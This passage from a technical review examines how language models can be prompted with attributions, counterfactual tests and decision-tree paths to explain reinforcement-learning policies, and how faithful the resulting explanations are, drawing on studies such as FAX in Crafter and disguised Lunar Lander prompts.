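A typical range or a percentile would be enough for this. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) instead fit a small decision tree to each feature to find the values that best separate the agent's actions, and use those values as the boundaries between "low" and "high". For a lander, "high" would then mean high enough to affect the agent's choice of action, which may not be high compared with other landings.

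### The decision and the reference state

The prompt has to name the action and the alternative, because an attribution of +3 could count towards either firing or doing nothing. This is harder when the action is a list of amounts, as with Portelli's agents, which decide each day how much of each stock to buy or sell. For reporting, Portelli averages these amounts and rounds the result to "sell", "hold" or "buy". An agent that buys half the stocks and sells the other half in equal amounts therefore counts as holding, and an LLM asked why it held would be explaining a decision the agent didn't make.

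If the lander's prompt omits the reference state, the LLM can still correctly write that the height counted against firing, but a reader may misunderstand it. The attribution compares the craft, at one metre, with one on the ground, so it means that being high counted against firing. A reader who pictures the craft coming down from the top of the screen will think of one metre as low and conclude that being low counted against firing, which is the opposite of how the policy works.

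The example prompt in *Explingo* also omits the baseline, as does the narrative generated from it. The prompt gives a house's living area as 2,090 square feet with a SHAP contribution of 16,382, which becomes an increase of about $16,400 in the predicted price in the narrative. SHAP measures such contributions from an average prediction. Readers probably assume a comparison with an average house, but there is no such obvious comparison for a landing craft.

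### Signs, cuts and percentages

If the prompt omits the signs of the attributions, the LLM has to guess from prior knowledge whether a feature counted for or against the action. It will tend to guess right for sensible policies and wrong for faulty ones, which most need explaining. The prompt should also define what a positive number means, since "positive" can be mistaken for "good". *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that predicts the error rate of an optical connection. Its prompt specifies that a positive SHAP value increases the error rate and that this is undesirable.

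Long lists of attributions need to be shortened, either before they reach the LLM or by the LLM itself. Zytek and colleagues pass on only the features with the largest absolute values, a top-k cut, while Rezaei and colleagues supply twelve features and have the LLM pick the two or three most influential. A script sorts features more reliably than an LLM, but leaving features out can mislead in either case. Suppose three features have attributions of +1.2, +1.0 and +0.9, and five others have −0.5 each. The top three all favour the action and add up to +3.1. But all eight add up to only +0.6, so if the reference score is zero, the policy barely preferred the action. An LLM given only the top three would describe that preference as strong.

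The prompt can account for the features it leaves out by adding a line such as "the other five features together: −2.5". Completeness makes this sum meaningful. Listing the strongest features for and against the action separately also helps, because otherwise one side could fill the whole list.

Percentages hide how large the attributions are. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values turns +3 and −1 into 75 and −25 percent, but +0.03 and −0.01 give the same percentages, so the LLM can't distinguish a firm preference from a near tie. Min–max scaling, which moves the smallest number to 0 and the largest to 1, is worse. It turns +3, 0 and −1 into 1, 0.25 and 0, so the only feature that counted against firing appears to have had no influence. The attributions are best left in the unit of the score and rounded to one or two decimals.

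### Features that belong together

Features often overlap. In *TalkToAgent*, a system that answers questions about a policy controlling water tanks, the state contains the water level in each of four tanks and how far two of those levels are from their targets, so the level of tank 1 affects two inputs. If a policy uses both, the credit is split between them, and either may fall below the cutoff even if tank 1 mattered most. Adding the attributions within a group avoids this and keeps the total correct, but the group's name must describe what the policy used. In the earlier example of a lander that worked out its speed from two height readings, the attributions for "height" summed to +2 and the explanation left out speed.

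Interactions are a separate problem, because features can jointly affect the score even if they are unrelated in the data. In the small lander, speed alone raises the score by 3, height alone changes nothing, and both together raise it by 2, so the interaction is 2 − 3 − 0 = −1. An LLM given these numbers could write that height changed nothing by itself but took one point off speed's effect. The IG values don't support that sentence, because removing the max from the policy removes the interaction but leaves the IG values the same.

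Rezaei and colleagues compared a prompt that included SHAP interaction values with a plain prompt that had only the SHAP values. They used 40 predictions of their optical-network model, and two experts rated the resulting texts without knowing which prompt had produced them.

| Rating | Plain prompt | Structured prompt with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Covers the most important points | 88.8% | 95.0% |
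| Usefulness (0 to 5) | 3.77 | 4.38 |

With 80 ratings per prompt, the difference in correctness is a single rating. The gains in coverage and usefulness are larger, but the better prompt also had more detailed instructions, so it is unclear how much the interaction values contributed.

One of those instructions would be risky for a policy. It requires the LLM to consult the interaction values and revise its conclusion if a feature's effect contradicts domain knowledge. Such a contradiction can be the fault that an engineer is looking for, as with the cloud controller that removed a machine under heavy load. An LLM that keeps revising until the explanation sounds sensible could hide that fault. The same instruction may be reasonable for an accurate prediction model.

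### Images and whole episodes

Game-playing policies often receive four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 unnamed inputs. A prompt needs names such as "ball" or "paddle". One can detect the objects on the screen and add up the attributions of each object's pixels, as in the *Breakout* study with the recoloured bricks. With signed sums, positive and negative attributions can cancel out within an object, while absolute sums favour large objects. Objects that the detector misses can't appear in the explanation.

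Another option is to show a picture of the attributions to an LLM that accepts images. *TalkToAgent* gives its LLM plots to interpret, along with a description of how to read them. For a handful of features, putting the numbers into the prompt as text is safer, because the LLM can misread a bar's length or a colour in a plot. With a saliency map, the LLM also has to recognize what is in the highlighted regions.

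Episodes have too many attributions to list in full. A landing of 200 steps with eight features has 1,600. Saulières describes studies that compute SHAP values for every state of one or more episodes to show each feature's effect on the policy as a whole. Counts are often better than averages, because averaging can cancel out positive and negative attributions or mix different actions. "In 37 of the 40 steps in which the main engine fired, falling speed had the largest positive attribution" allows an LLM to write "usually" but not "always". Adding the three exceptions would show it where the pattern fails.

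The explanation of a single decision can also include evidence about an episode. Portelli's prompts contain the features behind one trade, the reward that followed it, and "reward drivers", which are derived by relating attributions to average returns over 60-day windows. The LLM must refer to all of these when explaining why the agent probably acted as it did. Because the agent didn't know the reward when it acted, the LLM may explain the trade using hindsight.

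### What the LLM may not infer

Portelli's instructions limit the LLM to the supplied indicators and values, and forbid outside knowledge, predictions and any feature not on the list. They also tell the LLM to "still explain" the decision when some information is missing. For novice readers, they add that it should write "Insufficient information" if it can't derive the reasoning from the inputs. It isn't clear which of these two instructions applies when the inputs are incomplete. A script then flags any features in the explanation that weren't on the list, but Portelli notes that the script doesn't catch wrong signs, wrong values or unsupported causal claims.

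Some prompts call for conclusions that attributions can't support. Rezaei and colleagues have the LLM add practical advice on reducing the error rate. That advice has to come partly from the LLM's own knowledge of optical networks, since an attribution doesn't predict the effect of changing a feature. The task description can also lead to unsupported conclusions. If the lander's prompt began "This policy has learned to land softly", the LLM would probably give that goal as the reason for firing.

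For the lander's prompt, one supported sentence and three faulty ones might be:

| Sentence | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "Compared with a craft at rest on the ground, the falling speed raised the preference for firing by 3 points and the height lowered it by 1." | Supported: every part is in the prompt. |
| "The policy fired because the craft was falling and because it was a metre above the ground." | Reversed sign: height has an attribution of −1. |
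| "The policy fired the engine because it wanted a soft landing." | Invented goal: nothing in the prompt concerns goals or rewards. |
| "The policy fires the engine whenever the craft falls at 1.5 metres per second." | General rule from one state: at that speed and a height of 4, the score is zero. |

The reversed sign is the easiest fault to find, because the prompt contains the correct one. Without the reference state, even this fault would be uncertain, since the sentence would be right if the reference were a craft hovering at height 2. The sentence about the soft landing may well match what the designers wanted, which makes it hard to notice that the numbers don't support it. A milder version, "it fired to slow its fall", is even harder to judge because it can describe either what engines do or what the policy aims at, and many readers will take it as a claim about the policy's aim.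 Refuting the general rule requires running the policy at other heights, because the prompt covers only one state.

### Templates and examples

A script can write a sentence that the attributions support without using an LLM. It fills in the template "Compared with [reference state], [feature] [raised or lowered] the preference for [action] by [number] points" and chooses the verb from the attribution's sign. A correct script never reverses a sign or invents a goal, but it writes a separate sentence for each feature and can't answer follow-up questions.

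Terra and colleagues use an LLM to translate the user's question into a database query and a template to turn the result into text, such as "speed is high AND height is low". The result is a list of conditions under which the agent took an action, not a list of attributions. They had tried three LLMs for the final text, two versions of DeepSeek and one of Mixtral, but all three left out some information and made mistakes in presenting the rest. These models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

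*Explingo* gives a more favourable picture of LLM text. Zytek and colleagues had GPT-4o turn SHAP values into narratives about house prices, student results, poisonous mushrooms and PDF malware. The prompt contained a short instruction, a sentence on what the model predicts, and a list of features with their values and contributions. Some versions also had example narratives, either written by hand or generated by an LLM and kept only if they scored well. GPT-4o also graded the results for accuracy, completeness and fluency, with a separate prompt for each, while a formula based on word count scored conciseness. The best possible score is 4:

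| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| 1 hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| 5 hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| 1 hand-written, 3 generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

With a clear prompt and no examples, GPT-4o reported the numbers accurately but at length. Adding examples made the text shorter and closer to the desired style (which is how the study defines fluency), but somewhat less accurate. Part of this drop in accuracy may come from the grader, which matched human accuracy labels on 96 percent of 50 test narratives but rejected some correct narratives about mushrooms. The accuracy score of zero for the PDF narratives also lowers the averages.

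An LLM can also copy mistakes from examples. One of the hand-written narratives explains a prediction about a single student by stating that "male students tend to be more likely to fail", which generalizes from one case. For a policy, it seems safer to write the examples as carefully as the instructions, and to include one where the correct answer is that the reason can't be determined from the attributions. In Portelli's experiments, adding examples made LLMs mention unlisted features less often in some combinations of LLM and audience and more often in others.

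### Letting the LLM choose the tool

An LLM can't properly answer a question about goals or alternatives from a single prompt about attributions, so *TalkToAgent* lets an LLM choose what evidence to collect. It has five LLM components, all running on GPT-4.1 by default. The coordinator reads the question and selects a tool, and the explainer writes the answer. When a question requires new code, the coder writes it, the evaluator checks whether the result does what the user wanted, and the debugger suggests corrections.

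The policy in the experiments sets the voltages of two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and has to keep the lower two at target levels. For questions about which inputs mattered, the system runs DeepSHAP. For questions such as what the agent is trying to achieve in the long run, it simulates the following steps and splits the expected reward into its parts. For "what if" questions, it runs simulations with a different action, a more cautious or aggressive version of the policy, or a simple rule-based controller that the coder writes.

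The coordinator chose the right type of tool for 97.5 percent of 90 test questions when its prompt included examples, and for 96.6 percent without them. With the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, the figures were 88.7 and 85.0 percent. GPT-4.1 also extracted the details of the questions, such as times and voltages, without error. In a separate test with ten requests for rule-based controllers, the debugger reduced both attempts and failures. These results concern tool choice and code, and the paper assesses the explanations themselves only by discussing examples.

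In one example, the explainer answers a question about the policy's decision at 4,020 seconds. It correctly gives the largest attribution for each pump, +5.8 for pump 1 (from tank 2's deviation from its target) and −1.35 for pump 2 (from tank 1's deviation), but no unit or reference state. It then says that the agent is mainly adjusting pump 1 "to correct Tank 2's deviation from setpoint". This is probably true, because the reward penalizes such deviations, but it doesn't follow from the DeepSHAP values. The explainer most likely got this purpose from its prompt, which describes the system and instructs it to relate the results to that description.

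The paper also notes that this answer differs slightly from one shown earlier because of a correction to the SHAP code. The main conclusion stayed the same, but the LLM had explained the uncorrected values just as confidently, and nothing in its prompt could have revealed the mistake.

### Networks, trading and the missing IG study

Putting a policy's attributions into words is a recent idea. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that LLMs had until then explained policies only from descriptions of states and actions, recorded behaviour or similar material, not from feature importance. *EXPLORA* (2023) applied SHAP without an LLM to an agent that divides radio capacity among network slices (virtual networks sharing the same equipment). It found the values precise but too fine-grained and slow to compute, and criticized SHAP for not linking the agent's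 actions to their effect on network performance. An LLM could make such values easier to read, but it would have to invent that link unless the prompt supplied it. Terra and colleagues mention two later systems. NavChat combines an LLM with DeepSHAP to explain an agent's decisions, and a system by Ameur and colleagues uses an LLM to explain a network-slicing agent.

A non-exhaustive literature search found no study that gives an LLM the signed IG attributions for a single decision of a policy. Portelli's thesis comes closest. Portelli computes IG, SHAP, plain gradients and GradientSHAP (a relative of IG that uses random reference states) for four trading agents, then turns the results into lists of influential features, optionally with weights. Three LLMs then explain 144 trading decisions to novices and experts, using several versions of the prompt.

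The standard prompt for novices has fields for the action, the reward and the influential features, but none for the indicators' current values or the reference state. An LLM given this prompt can report that an indicator mattered, but not what reference state it was compared with.

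## Do the resulting explanations describe the policy or the language model's expectations?

Even with a complete prompt, an LLM can write something that the prompt doesn't support. Comparing its text with the attributions shows whether it reported the numbers correctly, but not whether the policy behaves as the text implies, which requires comparing the text with the policy itself.

In studies of LLM-written explanations, "faithfulness" often means a match with the attributions, on the assumption that the attributions are right. Here, as earlier, it means a match with the policy.

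### Signs, ranks and values

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) measured how accurately LLMs report attributions. Its 100 cases came from five public datasets, with models that predict outcomes such as whether a student will pass an exam or a patient will have a stroke. Each prompt contained a table of SHAP values with every feature's description, current value and average value. The LLM had to explain the four most important features in at most ten sentences. None of the models is a reinforcement learning policy, so the study only shows how well LLMs report a list of numbers.

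Another LLM call extracted the rank, sign and value that each text gave for each feature, and a script compared these with the SHAP table. Sign accuracy is the share of features whose direction of influence the text stated correctly. Rank and value accuracy are the same measure for the order of importance and the current values. A vague value such as "many" counted as correct, and swapping two features usually counted as two rank errors.

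The starting texts came from DeepSeek-V3-0324. He and Martens generated four sets and kept the worst, to leave room for improvement. Its accuracy was 99.0 percent for values, 95.8 percent for signs and 90.0 percent for ranks, but 31 of the 100 texts contained at least one error. With four features per text, about 17 signs were wrong.

Most of these errors were easy to fix. In the simplest set-up, the checker listed the features with errors and the kind of error in each, and the writer revised the text. After two revisions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, sign accuracy was 100 percent and only 3 texts still had reported errors. Llama 3.3 70B left 23 such texts, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp left 14, but only 5 when the feedback also included the correct sign, rank or value.

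Some of the remaining errors were the checker's mistakes. If one influence is described as "slight" and the next as "minor", it is unclear which is ranked higher. When five LLMs read each text and voted, only one of Claude's texts still had a reported error.

Editing for style introduced errors. He and Martens also tried adding an LLM component that suggested ways to make the text more coherent. With it, Claude had 28 flawed texts after two revisions, hardly fewer than the 30 the checker found at the start of that run. Some suggestions grouped similar features, which broke the order of importance, and others reversed a feature's influence to fit common sense. Accuracy also fell when the texts covered eight features, the number in Lunar Lander, instead of four.

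Even a perfect score on these measures would not show what the model relied on. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP on a credit-risk model with LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to the outputs around an input. The two methods' overall rankings shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. An LLM could copy either ranking accurately and name a different main reason depending on which one it was given.

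### Surprising signs

In one student case, SHAP gave the absence of family support a positive influence on the prediction that the student would pass. The LLM described the influence as negative, as most people would expect. He and Martens found enough errors like this to give them their own category.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) raises the same concern about "counterintuitive" signs. It also uses a simple test for an LLM's prior knowledge. The researchers trained the model being explained without protected personal attributes, so they have no SHAP values, and any mention of them in a text must come from the LLM. For Lunar Lander, a script could search the explanations for mentions of fuel, which isn't among the features.

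A feature's name alone can suggest to an LLM whether the feature raises or lowers the output. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), LLMs classified financial data and then stated how each feature had influenced them. Their statements often contradicted the SHAP values computed from their own outputs. For Gemma-2-9B, asking for a rationale raised agreement only from 50 to 57 percent. The paper attributes the mismatch to associations with the words in the feature names. An LLM that explains a separate policy has the correct signs in its prompt and should do much better, but similar feature names could still influence its explanation.

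With a faulty policy, such as the cloud controller that removed a machine under heavy load, a reversed sign could hide the fault.

An LLM's prior knowledge also makes sign accuracy hard to interpret. If 95 of 100 signs are what anyone would guess from the feature names, an LLM that ignored the attributions would score 95 percent. A more informative test would alter the prompt, for example by changing the attribution for height in the small lander's prompt from −1 to +1, and the score from 2 to 4 so that the sum still fits. An LLM that uses the numbers should now write that height raised the preference for firing. If it still writes that height lowered it, it did not get that claim from the attributions.

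### Lunar Lander in disguise

Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, altered the prompt in a different way to test whether LLMs explain an agent's failures from the recorded data or from what they remember about a well-known environment. They collected 91 failures of DQN policies, 44 from Lunar Lander and 47 from Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the agent must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 then explained each failure.

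The prompts contained no attributions. For Lunar Lander, they listed the states, actions and rewards of the last 50 steps. In one example, the craft's tilt grows from about 29 to 118 degrees over these steps, and the last reward is −100. For the disguised version, the researchers removed every reference to "Lunar Lander" and reversed the representation of the state. They used this version only for the 44 Lunar Lander failures.

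GPT-5 graded all the explanations, including its own, on six qualities. It judged correctness by comparing each explanation with one written by a person. One of the researchers read the graded explanations and found the grades mostly reliable. The researchers describe this review as a plausibility check rather than a formal study.

With the disguise, correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 and rose for DeepSeek-R1. The explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became more concise and got similar or higher grades for helpfulness, even though they were less correct. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues consider the changes in correctness consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 drawing on memory and DeepSeek-R1 relying more on the data. They add that the differences were modest and that the disguise may have been too weak. An LLM trained on a lot of text about Lunar Lander could still recognize it from eight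 numbers per step, two of them always 0 or 1.

Correctness may also have dropped because the environment's name is useful information. From the name, the LLM can tell that the object is a spacecraft that must touch down gently and upright, so even an LLM that reads the data carefully would do worse without it. Using GPT-5 as the judge is less of a problem here than in comparisons between LLMs, since any preference GPT-5 has for its own writing should affect both versions of the prompt.

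The study is also limited as evidence about policies because its correctness grade measures whether the LLM understood what happened, which it could do without knowing anything about why the policy chose its actions. For example, "The craft tipped over and hit the ground too fast" can be a correct explanation of a crash regardless of what the policy's network responded to.

The researchers also compared short prompts with longer ones that included the environment's documentation. The longer prompts lowered the grades, mainly for conciseness and following instructions. Correctness improved only for Llama 3.2, the smallest LLM. This suggests that including all the documentation isn't worthwhile. The result is consistent with the advice to explain names and signs in the prompt, because the short Lunar Lander prompts already named every feature.

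### Testing a claim on the policy

Neither study checked the text against what the model or policy does with a different input. For the small lander, checking a claim takes one evaluation. Suppose an LLM writes that height does not matter. In the original state, with speed 1.5 and height 1, the score for firing is 2. Raising the height to 3 lowers the score to max(0, 3 − 3) = 0. This removes the preference for firing, so the claim is false.

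Other claims need other changes:

| Claim | Change to the state | New score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Height does not matter." | Height from 1 to 3 | 0 | Refuted |
| "It fired because the craft was falling." | Speed from 1.5 to 0 | 0 | Corroborated |
| "It fires whenever the craft falls at 1.5 metres per second." | Height from 1 to 4 | 0 | Refuted |
| "It fired because it wanted a soft landing." | None that would settle it | – | Inconclusive |

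The result of a test can depend on the size of the change. At height 2, the score is 1 and the policy still prefers to fire, so a test that looked only at the action would seem to confirm that height does not matter. At a speed of only 0.6, the score is still 0.2, so at this height the policy prefers to fire even in a slow fall. Setting the speed to zero would not reveal this, and would support the claim that the craft fired because it was falling *fast*.

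Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, automate such tests. Their system, Faithful Agentic XAI or FAX (XAI stands for explainable AI), has an LLM check its own draft against the policy:

1. The LLM reads the user's question, the state and the policy's action, and calls tools to gather evidence.
2. It writes a draft explanation.
3. It splits the draft into separate claims and notes what evidence each one rests on.
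4. For each doubtful claim, it plans a change to the state that could show the claim to be false, and runs the policy on the changed state. It may make up to three tool calls per claim.
5. It writes the final explanation from the draft and the test results.

Four tools are available for the first step. One computes SHAP values, and another summarizes the five most important moments of the episode. A third searches for a counterfactual, a small change to the state that would make the policy act differently. The last, state editing, applies any change the LLM asks for and returns the policy's new action and Q-values.

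Only state editing and the counterfactual search are available for checking claims, because their results come directly from running the policy. Kim and colleagues call such tools "inherently faithful". The term applies to the specific result, such as that the policy would move left if a certain tree were gone, but not to any general lesson an LLM draws from it.

In one example, the draft explanation is that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritized gathering iron. To test this, the LLM can remove everything related to iron from the state and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. If it does, the claim counts as refuted, and the final explanation must drop or rewrite it. If the action changes as predicted, the claim counts as corroborated. If the test fails or its result is ambiguous, the test is inconclusive, and the LLM must leave the claim out or express doubt about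 it.

These verdicts can be wrong. Suppose an agent flees when either of two monsters is near, and both are. Removing one monster leaves the action unchanged, which would refute the claim that this monster was a reason to flee. Yet removing both would show that each was enough on its own. An edit can also produce a state that couldn't occur in the game. Kim and colleagues recommend treating such tests as inconclusive, which requires someone to notice that the state is impossible.

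### Three policies in Crafter

Kim and colleagues tested FAX in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. The agent collects wood and stone, makes tools, fights monsters and sleeps. Its state has 104 named features, including the contents of the map around it, its inventory and its health.

Three DQN policies were trained with different rewards. Diamond Seeker gets extra reward for diamond-related achievements and Item Hoarder for a larger inventory, while Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. Two of these policies can choose the same action in the same state and still react differently when the state changes. An LLM that gives the usual reason for that action, such as that wood is needed for tools, can't describe both correctly. The LLM's prompt also includes a warning that the policy has its own unknown goals.

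The test has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a state and a question. Ten questions are about why the policy does something, such as making a pickaxe instead of a sword. Eleven are about what it would do under different circumstances, for example with an empty inventory. Ten are about when it would attack a monster or go to sleep, and ten are about its plans.

The main score measures simulatability, with an LLM in place of a human reader. The LLM receives the state, the question and the explanation, and makes five predictions. Each prediction consists of a claim from the explanation, a change to the state that would test the claim, and the action the policy should then take. A program runs the policy on each changed state, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Qwen3-32B both writes the explanations and makes the predictions.

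| Explanation | Why | What if | When | Plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM without tools | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Raw output of the tools | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| LLM that uses the tools freely | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| FAX without verification | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| FAX | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Without verification, access to SHAP values and the other tools hardly improved the explanations. They scored 0.17 or 0.18, compared with 0.14 for an LLM that had only the state, the chosen action and the relative Q-values of the top actions. With verification, the average rose to 0.46, though more than half of the predictions were still wrong.

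Kim and colleagues also had the LLM reflect on the same drafts without testing anything, to check whether any second look might have helped. The revised explanations scored 0.18, the same as the unrevised drafts. FAX scored 0.40 in this run, somewhat less than before because the evaluating LLM generates new predictions each time. It did better than reflection alone in 34 of the 41 scenarios and worse in 4. The improvement evidently came from running the policy, since the LLM couldn't find the false claims by rereading its own text.

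Readers couldn't have found them from the style either. On a scale from 0 to 1, LLM ratings of the explanations without tools were 0.99 for fluency and 0.85 for informativeness, compared with 0.97 and 0.90 for FAX. Under the rating instructions, an explanation doesn't have to be correct to count as informative, so these ratings measure something close to plausibility.

### Did the LLM make the evidence worse?

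On the "why" questions, the raw tool output scored 0.31, while the three kinds of unverified LLM text scored between 0.08 and 0.13. The LLM may well have made useful evidence less useful by turning it into sentences. An LLM can blur a specific result into a general statement, or add a familiar reason that leads to wrong predictions.

But the comparison can't show that LLMs spoil attributions in particular, because the raw output contained counterfactuals and a summary of the episode as well as SHAP values. A counterfactual gives a change to the state that makes the policy act differently, and a program has checked this by running the policy. If the evaluating LLM repeated a counterfactual as its prediction, the prediction was bound to be right. The 0.31 could therefore come largely from the counterfactuals.

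The LLMs with tools also chose which tools to call, whereas the raw output included results from every tool except state editing, which needs a specific instruction. Some of the difference may therefore come from what evidence the LLMs collected rather than how they described it. The order is reversed on "what if" questions, where LLM text with tools scored 0.28 or 0.34 and raw output scored 0.19.

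The sample is also small. Each method has 150 predictions, from three runs of five predictions on each of the same ten scenarios. An experiment could test the effect of putting attributions into words by giving the evaluator only the SHAP values in one condition and an LLM's description of the same values in the other.

### Passing the test without knowing the model

A weakness of simulatability is that an explanation based on general knowledge can score well when the model behaves as everyone expects. Kim and colleagues repeated their comparison on three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and repeat offending (COMPAS). The models predict one of two classes, so a random explanation should score about 0.5. The LLM without tools scored 0.74 on average, more than any other method, including FAX with 0.70. Its explanations came from general knowledge about what makes diabetes or a bad loan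 likely, and this was enough to predict how the models would react.

They then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models. These features were blood glucose, the loan amount and the number of prior crimes, so an LLM would still be inclined to mention them even though the new models couldn't use them.

| Dataset | No tools, original model | No tools, retrained model | FAX, original model | FAX, retrained model |
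|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| German credit | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

On COMPAS, the score of the LLM without tools fell below chance, as one would expect if it kept explaining predictions by prior crimes, but on the diabetes data it rose. FAX's score stayed about the same throughout. For the retrained models, the paper reports an average of 0.60 for the LLM without tools, but the three values in the appendix average 0.63. FAX averages 0.71, against 0.67 for both LLM systems that used the tools without a verification step, a far smaller advantage than in Crafter. The LLM without tools was also at a disadvantage because its prompt lacked the dataset description that FAX received.

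A test on Lunar Lander would have the same problem as the familiar datasets. A well-trained policy fires its main engine when the craft is low and falling fast, and an LLM can write that without seeing the attributions. A reader could use its explanation to predict many of the policy's actions correctly. A study that reports high simulatability for explanations based on attributions therefore needs to compare them with explanations the same LLM writes without the attributions. Including policies that behave unusually, like the three Crafter policies, also helps.

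### How much of the 0.46 is understanding?

In the tests on the three datasets, a prediction counts for only 0.3 if it copies a change that the explanation already states, because copying doesn't test the explanation's broader claims. Kim and colleagues describe no such reduction for Crafter, where it would matter more because FAX runs state edits before it writes the final text. The text may report the results of these edits, for example that the agent would still collect wood with an empty inventory, and the evaluating LLM can reuse the same edit and be right. Such a statement is true and may be exactly what the user asked for, but a correct prediction based on it shows only that the evaluator can repeat what the explanation says. It is unclear how much this adds to FAX's score, though the published explanations and scores should be enough to find out.

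The predictions also depend on the explanation, because the evaluator derives its five tests from the claims in each text. Bolder claims therefore face harder tests. For example, "The policy fires whenever the craft falls fast" can be wrong in many states, while "the policy fired here, where the craft was low and falling" describes only one. FAX's final prompt tells the LLM to be conservative with conjectures, so part of FAX's advantage might come from claiming less. The informativeness ratings are weak evidence against this, because FAX and its version without verification both got 0.90. A fairer test would use the same set of changed states for every explanation.

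All changes start from the state in the question, so even a perfect score would not show how well the explanation predicts the policy in quite different situations.

The choice of evaluator also noticeably affects the scores. With the smaller Qwen3-8B making the predictions, FAX scored 0.28, raw tool output 0.17 and FAX without verification 0.16. FAX still came first, but its lead over the raw output shrank from 0.26 to 0.11. Both evaluators belong to the same model family as the LLM that wrote the explanations. No people took part in the test, and an LLM reader's score can't replace the prediction studies with human readers.

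### Which LLMs, and at what cost

The FAX results come only from Qwen3 models. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues used GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and a small Llama 3.2, while He and Martens used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium 3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Considerably stronger LLMs have appeared since, and these results may not hold for them. A stronger LLM will probably copy signs more reliably and plan better tests. It may also have more information about popular environments, which would make it easier to write a convincing explanation without using the evidence. Even a very capable LLM would need to run the policy to test its claims.

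Checking claims uses many tokens. FAX used 38,663 per question on average, compared with 14,855 without verification, 5,958 for the LLM that used the tools freely and about 500 for the LLM without tools. Most of FAX's tokens come from resending the growing conversation to the LLM at every step. Running the policy itself takes very little compute, especially for a network as small as the lander's.

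## Do other kinds of evidence, or a trained explainer, work better than attributions?

In Crafter, SHAP values and other tools barely improved an LLM's explanations until the LLM also tested its claims by running the policy. One reason may be how much an attribution leaves out. "+3 for speed, −1 for height" contains no threshold, no consequence and nothing about other states, so an LLM that wants to mention these has to guess. Other kinds of evidence supply some of them. For the small lander at speed 1.5 and height 1, an LLM might receive any of the following (the percentage and the simulated crash are invented):

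| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Attributions | Speed +3, height −1, compared with a craft at rest on the ground |
| Decision path | Speed is above 1 and height is below 2, so fire |
| Rule from many states | When speed is high and height is low, the policy fires in 95 percent of recorded cases |
| Simulation | If the craft does not fire now, it crashes |

### The path through a decision tree

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, train a tree to imitate a policy. To explain one action, they follow the tree from the top with the current state, turn the questions and answers along the way (the decision path) into text, and put that text into a prompt. The prompt also describes the environment, defines a decision path and gives a few example explanations.

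A tree trained only on recorded behaviour makes small mistakes that lead it into states the recordings don't cover. Zhang and colleagues therefore use DAgger, which lets the tree act, looks up what the original policy would have done in the states the tree reaches, and retrains the tree on the enlarged data. They describe their method as needing only observed states and actions, but DAgger also needs a policy that can be run on new states. Unlike IG, it doesn't need the network's weights or gradients.

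A tree path contains thresholds and covers a whole region of states. In the small lander, the policy favours firing in every state with speed s above 1 and height h below 2, because 2s is then larger than h. But the true boundary is the slanted line h = 2s, which a tree that splits on one feature at a time can only approximate with steps. At speed 0.9 and height 1, the policy still favours firing, although this state lies outside the path's region. An LLM that writes "it fires only above speed 1" therefore describes the policy wrongly, even though it reports the tree correctly.

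The prompt makes this kind of mistake more likely. The version printed in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) includes the words "the agent chooses to look at a subset of features", but it is the tree that uses a subset. When a user asks why a medic ignored a victim in a nearby room, the LLM replies that either the observation lacked the victim or the medic didn't consider it. A third possibility is that the policy responds to the victim, but the tree uses a different feature that predicts the same action.

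### What the paths add, and what people noticed

The main test is a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims, some of whom are under the rubble. The test uses three kinds of agent. Rescue agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, Search agents explore every room first, and Fixed agents move in a set pattern and ignore everything else.

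GPT-4 explained their actions from a decision path, from a sample of the agent's past states and actions, or from the current observation alone. A human expert then checked whether each explanation identified the agent's strategy. The figures for Rescue and Search come from ambiguous states, in which both kinds of agent would make the same move:

| Agent | Decision path | Past states and actions | Observation alone |
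|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the decision path, GPT-4 assumed that the agent was rescuing people, as a sensible agent would, and it scored well whenever that was true. The same reliance on prior knowledge inflated scores on the diabetes and credit data. Providing the decision path largely overcame this reliance.

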